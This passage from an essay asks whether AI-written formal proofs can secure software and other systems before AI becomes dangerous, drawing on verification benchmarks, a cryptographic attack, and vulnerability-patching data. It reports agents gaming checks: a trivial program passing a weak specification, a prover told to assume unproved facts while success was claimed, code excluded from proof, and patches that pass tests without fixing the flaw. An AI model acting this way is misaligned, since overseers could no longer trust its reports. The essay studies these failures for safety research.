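AI has improved rapidly at the proving part. Many of the tests use Dafny or Verus, languages in which the programmer adds hints and an automatic solver searches for the proof. DafnyBench contains 782 programs with specifications, and the model has to supply the hints. The best published result in June 2024 was 68%. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) reported 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. In June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson et al., 2026) reported that an agent that repairs its hints using the verifier's error messages had solved 725 of the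 782, or 92.7%.

Bursuc and colleagues also set a harder task, in which nine models received only a specification and had to write both the program and its proof. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The tasks differ between languages, and the models had few attempts, so the Lean figure is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

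Their inspection of the successes is more relevant to safety. They read five randomly chosen solutions for each language and problem source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. Where a specification was weak, models sometimes gave a trivial program, like `lazySort`. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the proof was valid but the task was not the intended one.

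*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole software projects instead of single functions. It translated 43 real projects into Lean, with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications, and gave agents 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs. It completed only 27 of the 43 projects, because the unproved specifications clustered in a few projects and depended on facts about the whole system. The number of completed projects matters more for a safety guarantee, since a single unproved specification can hide a dangerous bug. Both results probably understate what current models can do, because stronger ones such as GPT-6 Astra have come out since.

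The specifications also left the agents free to change the algorithms. In five cases they replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one, and proved all 250 specifications. When they had to use the original algorithms, they proved 201. Ye and colleagues judged the replacements correct, and most users would accept some loss of speed. But the replacements show that an agent will sacrifice a quality, such as speed, that the specification doesn't require.

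*Vero* also lets an agent submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors while the researchers were building the test. This check can't catch the sorting mistake, because a specification that is too weak is easy to satisfy.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment for separating the two skills. It started from 500 real bug reports in Python projects, each with a known correct fix and hidden tests. For each report, agents wrote a formal specification of the repaired behavior, a program that meets it, and a proof. One report concerned a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the box around the plot and each side of the box to touch some point. Without the second requirement, a box a million units wide would satisfy the specification.

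Ma and colleagues then tested each specification. It had to reject the old buggy code and versions of the correct code with small deliberate changes. AI auditors also tried to write wrong programs that satisfied it. For sorting, an auditor would probably have written something like `lazySort`.

They then gave the bug reports to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions:

| Help with the bug report | Bugs fixed, by the hidden tests |
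|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| The agent writes its own specification and proves its fix against it | No improvement |
| A correct specification | 95.1% |

With a correct specification, the agent's failure rate fell from 15% to 4.9%. Proving against the right specification is therefore useful, and the agent was good at it. When the agent wrote its own specification, the extra proof work brought no improvement. The usual fault was that the specification covered only part of the required behavior. The hidden tests also somewhat overstate the agent's success, since about a quarter of the fixes that passed them had flaws that the formal specification exposed.

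Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the agent's own specifications passed their audit, but that the failure rate was 51% for bugs the agent fixed and 92% for bugs it didn't. These figures can't all describe the same set of specifications, because if at least 51% failed in each group, at most 49% could have passed overall. With 85% of bugs fixed, the two failure rates imply that about 57% of the specifications were faulty, while the pass rate implies 44%, so roughly half were faulty whichever figure is right.

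AI also wrote the correct specifications in this experiment, but the agents could see the correct fix and the tests, and they kept revising until the auditors failed to break the result. AI can therefore write a faithful specification when it has the right answer to compare with, but people writing a safety specification for a new kind of AI system have no such answer.

These results fit the meaning view best. The catch-up view is right that skill at proving carries over to software, but safety also requires skill at specification, and the evidence that this carries over is much weaker. That evidence also comes mostly from one model, so it shows a gap in 2026 but not whether the gap is closing.

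### Security software that passed every proof

A well-supervised project can do better than the benchmarks suggest. Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet had AI agents write encryption and communication software in SPARK, a language with an automatic prover. His paper *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that the prover established 49,280 separate facts about the code, such as that no calculation overflows. The agents' version of one component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version. The saving in human time was 40-fold, or 20-fold including review and setup, but this rests on a single comparison.

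Two bugs got through the proofs. SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, derives its keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The opening handshake still worked because it did not depend on the order, but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs for that component covered only run-time errors, so nobody had specified the order. The other bug was in an encoding routine that was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for larger ones.

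Both are omissions like the one in the sorting example, and Philipp found both by comparing the software with something outside the proof. The SSH code failed when connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, and the official test data exposed the encoding bug. Safety engineers have nothing like OpenSSH to check a definition of harm against. They can test an AI system, but guaranteed-safe AI was meant to supply the confidence that testing can't.

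The agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some facts it could not prove and then reporting success, which is like using `sorry` in Lean. After Philipp banned this, it excluded pieces of code from proof. A person caught the first trick, and software can block some versions of it, as Comparator does for Lean. A dishonest specification is harder to detect because it can look like an ordinary mistake.

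*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) applies the untrusted-author idea to verified programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. Agents built these checkers but could not edit the specifications. For the code tested, Verus no longer had to trust Z3, the large solver it normally relies on. One of the checkers was as fast as the fastest unverified one. The paper concludes that specifications are "where human attention now belongs".

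### Results that would show transfer, or its failure

Repeating Ma and colleagues' experiment with each new generation of models could show whether the skill carries over to software. The main measure would be the gap, now about ten percentage points, between agents' results with a supplied specification and with one they write themselves. The skill would have carried over if that gap closed because agents' own specifications improved, and nearly all of those specifications passed an audit by people who had not seen the agents' code. If agents completed all 43 *Vero* projects but about half of their own specifications still failed the audit, they would only have become better at proving what someone else had specified.

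Physical systems need a different test, because there is no hidden correct answer to compare against. Engineers could pick a system with well-understood physics, such as the controller for part of a power grid, and use AI to write the world model, the specification and the proof. A separate team would then search for harmful outcomes in a detailed simulator and on real equipment, and trace each one to an error in the proof, the specification or the model. The engineers should also record how often the verifier blocks harmless actions, since a system that blocked every action would pass the test.

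The skill would have carried over if the attackers found very little, the controller still did its job, and the human hours needed for the model and specification fell from one project to the next. The clearest sign of failure would be a proof that took an afternoon, followed by months in which the attackers kept finding harms that the specification left out or the model got wrong. One success on a power grid would still be little evidence that the approach works for an AI that talks to people, and Ammann herself does not recommend it for that use.

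## Whether checkable proof arrives before dangerous capability

A verified power-grid controller protects people only if engineers install it before someone can use AI to attack the grid. Whether proof can make AI safe therefore depends on both timing and how good AI becomes at proving things.

### Three dates

The ability date for a kind of task is when AI can first do it informally. The proof date is when AI can first supply machine-checked proofs for tasks of that kind. The harm date is when somebody can first use AI's skill at such tasks to do serious damage. The lag is the time from the ability date to the proof date.

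If causing harm takes nothing more than informal ability, the harm date is the same as the ability date. Any positive lag then leaves a period in which the danger exists and the proof does not. Two other things change the length of that period. Harm may come later because it also requires something else, such as a laboratory or a model that its developer hasn't released. Protection may also come later than the proof, because people take time to install what engineers have proved safe. So:

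exposed period = lag + installation time − delay before harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes one month to write and prove a safe replacement for a widely used program, users take six months to install it, and attackers get a capable model four months after its developer does. Users are exposed for 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 months. If writing and proving the replacement took a day instead of a month, users would still be exposed for about two months.

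Four months is a realistic estimate of how long models anyone can download take to match the cyberattack capabilities of closed models. The UK AI Security Institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A developer's head start also includes the time it spends testing a model before release.

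The lags measured earlier give very different answers for different kinds of claim:

| Claim | Lag | Within a four-month head start? |
|---|---|---|
| One theorem in a field that Mathlib covers | Hours to days | Yes |
| A large theory that Mathlib lacks | 24 days to about six months | Sometimes |
| Software with a supplied specification | Under 90 minutes for 27 of 43 test projects, unmeasured for the largest programs | Probably, before installation |
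| A physical system | Unknown | Unknown |

The lag in mathematics is probably shorter than the lag in security. A prose proof and its Lean version concern the same theorem, but an attacker has to find only one way into a program, while a defender has to prove that there is none. AI can therefore become dangerous at finding flaws well before it can prove that a program of the same size has none.

### The attack on HAWK

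HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for showing that a message comes from its sender. Its designers entered it in a competition for schemes that could resist quantum computers, run by NIST, the US standards agency, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the Claude Mythos Preview model then found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

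HAWK's keys depend on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the attack uses a hidden symmetry in that lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Two copies of Claude investigated. One gave up too early, and the other found a way to make the attack work. The researcher running the project was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and gave mostly nontechnical advice.

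For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed any version.

Experts could confirm the attack without a formal proof because it runs from start to finish. A researcher can create a pair of keys, give the attack only the public one, and see whether it returns the secret one. Anthropic sent its findings to HAWK's designers in June and published them on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication. The designers had already known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours don't measure how long the evaluation took. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they had confirmed the central claim before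 withdrawing HAWK.

In the same project, Claude improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened form has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. The attack requires the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Claude took about a week to find it, and two researchers who were not cryptographers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

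A Lean proof might have saved much of that month. But an attack does damage only if someone can run it, and anyone who can run it can test it that way. Attackers lose very little without a formal proof, so the harm date for this kind of work is very close to the ability date.

Better provers might not have protected HAWK either. Proving that a signature scheme has no efficient attack would also settle P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Cryptographers usually prove the weaker claim that breaking the scheme would require solving a mathematical problem they believe is hard. A machine-checked proof of that kind would have remained valid after Claude's attack, because the attack showed that the underlying problem was easier than people had thought. For cryptographic designs, defenders have to rely on finding the attacks first, as Anthropic did here.

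### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI now finds software flaws on a much larger scale than it used to. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November. Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's news report *Google* (2026). Epoch AI thinks easier discovery is almost certainly one cause of the increase, but perhaps not the only one.

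Repair is much slower. In a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) follows the flaws that its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

More than half of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them will be wrong. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

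By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a message by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Even if all 629 patches now known were for flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later. The share of real flaws left open was probably lower, because some reports turn out to be duplicates or mistakes.

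VulnCheck's critical report *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts even fewer fixes. It lists 217, with only 15 added between early September and early November, while Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the difference. The 217 are flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that the public figures leave out what Anthropic's commercial partners fix in their own products.

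VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and rated six others as minor. Each false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

AI can also write patches, but they need checking. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. Both had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a guard that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six flaws is a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a proof against a good specification covers every route to a flaw, including those that nobody thought to test.

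Proof is also well suited to most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. About two-thirds of the 95 public records in its main list are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use or uses memory it has already released. The specification that rules these out is essentially the same for every program, so nobody has to work out what each program is meant to do. The others include logins that let in the wrong person, and to rule those out, someone has to specify who is allowed to do what. The list may not be typical, since it includes only flaws that Anthropic has made public.

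Few of these flaws have led to attacks so far. VulnCheck found attacks using 2 of the 442 that it credits to Anthropic, and *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar rate for AI-found flaws in general. However, Google counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers had used in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, which is an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

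Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then attack users who haven't updated. If so, releasing a verified fix also increases the risk to users until they install it.

### A rule of proof before use

The guaranteed-safe AI proposal is an ambitious version of a simple rule: nobody uses an AI's output until a machine has checked a proof that it is acceptable. To apply the rule to code, a person would first write and freeze the specification. If the AI didn't supply a proof by a deadline, people would review the code by hand or keep using the old version.

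The rule has little downside in mathematics. It would have delayed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result by only 17 hours, and no one would have lost anything by waiting.

In software, the rule delays correct code whenever the AI can't prove it. Suppose the AI writes 100 patches, 80 of them good, and can prove 60 of the good ones. Without the rule, 20 faulty patches go into use. With the rule and a correct specification, none do, but 40 patches wait for human review, and half of them are good. Every good patch that waits leaves a known flaw open. If the AI could prove 78 of the 80 instead, the rule would delay only two good patches. A sensible version would therefore start with new code, where the old program can keep running, and leave urgent repairs to human reviewers.

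Proof also becomes more valuable as other forms of oversight weaken. Developers often monitor an AI model by having another model read the reasoning it writes down before acting. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that it will become harder as models become more capable. A kernel checks only the finished proof, so it works equally well on a model that writes down none of its reasoning.

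But many of the actions that monitors watch, such as sending an email or running a command on a company's server, have no specification to prove them against. The rule also binds only the people who adopt it. It can stop a hospital from running an AI's faulty code, but it can't stop an attacker from using unproven code to break into the hospital. Proof helps against attackers only by making the targets harder to break into, so the formula must again include installation time.

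### Three forecasts

Optimists expect verification to arrive in time. Defenders usually get the strongest models first, and a head start of four months is long compared with a proof that takes hours or days. A developer could use that time to find flaws in the most important programs and replace the worst parts with verified code. Similarly, a friendly team found the weakness in HAWK before anyone relied on the scheme. Attackers have so far used only about 1% of AI-found flaws, which suggests that defenders have some time to spare. The lag for large proofs also fell from years to weeks in about a year, and people who expected slower progress have mostly been wrong.

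This forecast assumes that the lag for real software will fall as fast as it did for theorems, and that installation will be finished before the head start ends. The second assumption is weaker, given how many flaws still had no patch after five months.

Another forecast is that proof will arrive in time only for digital systems. A kernel can check a proof about a program, but not whether a model of a virus is right. techUK, a British industry group, summarizes UK AISI's testing as showing that AI models know far more chemistry and biology than people with PhDs, and that agents can increasingly help with parts of biological design. Harm in the physical world also takes materials and laboratory skill, so it may come well after AI models have the dangerous ability, but nobody knows whether proof will arrive before then.

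People who make this forecast assume that the physical lag will stay long because the science is missing, as Dickson argues. They could be wrong if simple rules, such as Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences, are enough, because AI could probably soon verify the software that enforces them.

The pessimistic forecast is that verification will arrive after dangerous capability, even for software. Pessimists argue that faster provers would help little because people still have to write specifications, review reports, and install updates, and these are the slow steps. Closed models' lead over downloadable ones has shrunk, and attackers don't need a proof or anyone's permission. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that rapid progress has already outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. The forecast assumes that the human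 steps will not speed up much. That may also prove wrong, since AI can help review reports and test patches, and a company that controls its own servers can update them in a day.

The pessimists seem closest to right about software that is already in wide use, because people cause most of the delay there. The optimists have a good case about mathematics and new code with a clear specification. The evidence on physical systems is too thin to favor either side.

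Software offers the quickest way to decide between the forecasts. Researchers could follow 100 widely used open-source programs and record, for each serious flaw, how long it took to find, to repair with a proof, and to install on most machines. They would compare the total with the gap between closed and downloadable models, which UK AISI already measures:

| Observation | Forecast it would support |
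|---|---|
| The total falls below the gap and stays there | In time, at least for software |
| Proofs take hours, but installation still takes longer than the gap | Late |
| The total falls below the gap, but verified physical systems keep failing when outside teams attack them | Only for digital systems |
| Attackers often get into verified programs through things the specification left out | Late, because of specifications |

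The researchers should also track how many flaws attackers exploit. If that number stayed flat while discoveries multiplied, a long period of exposure would matter much less than the formula suggests.
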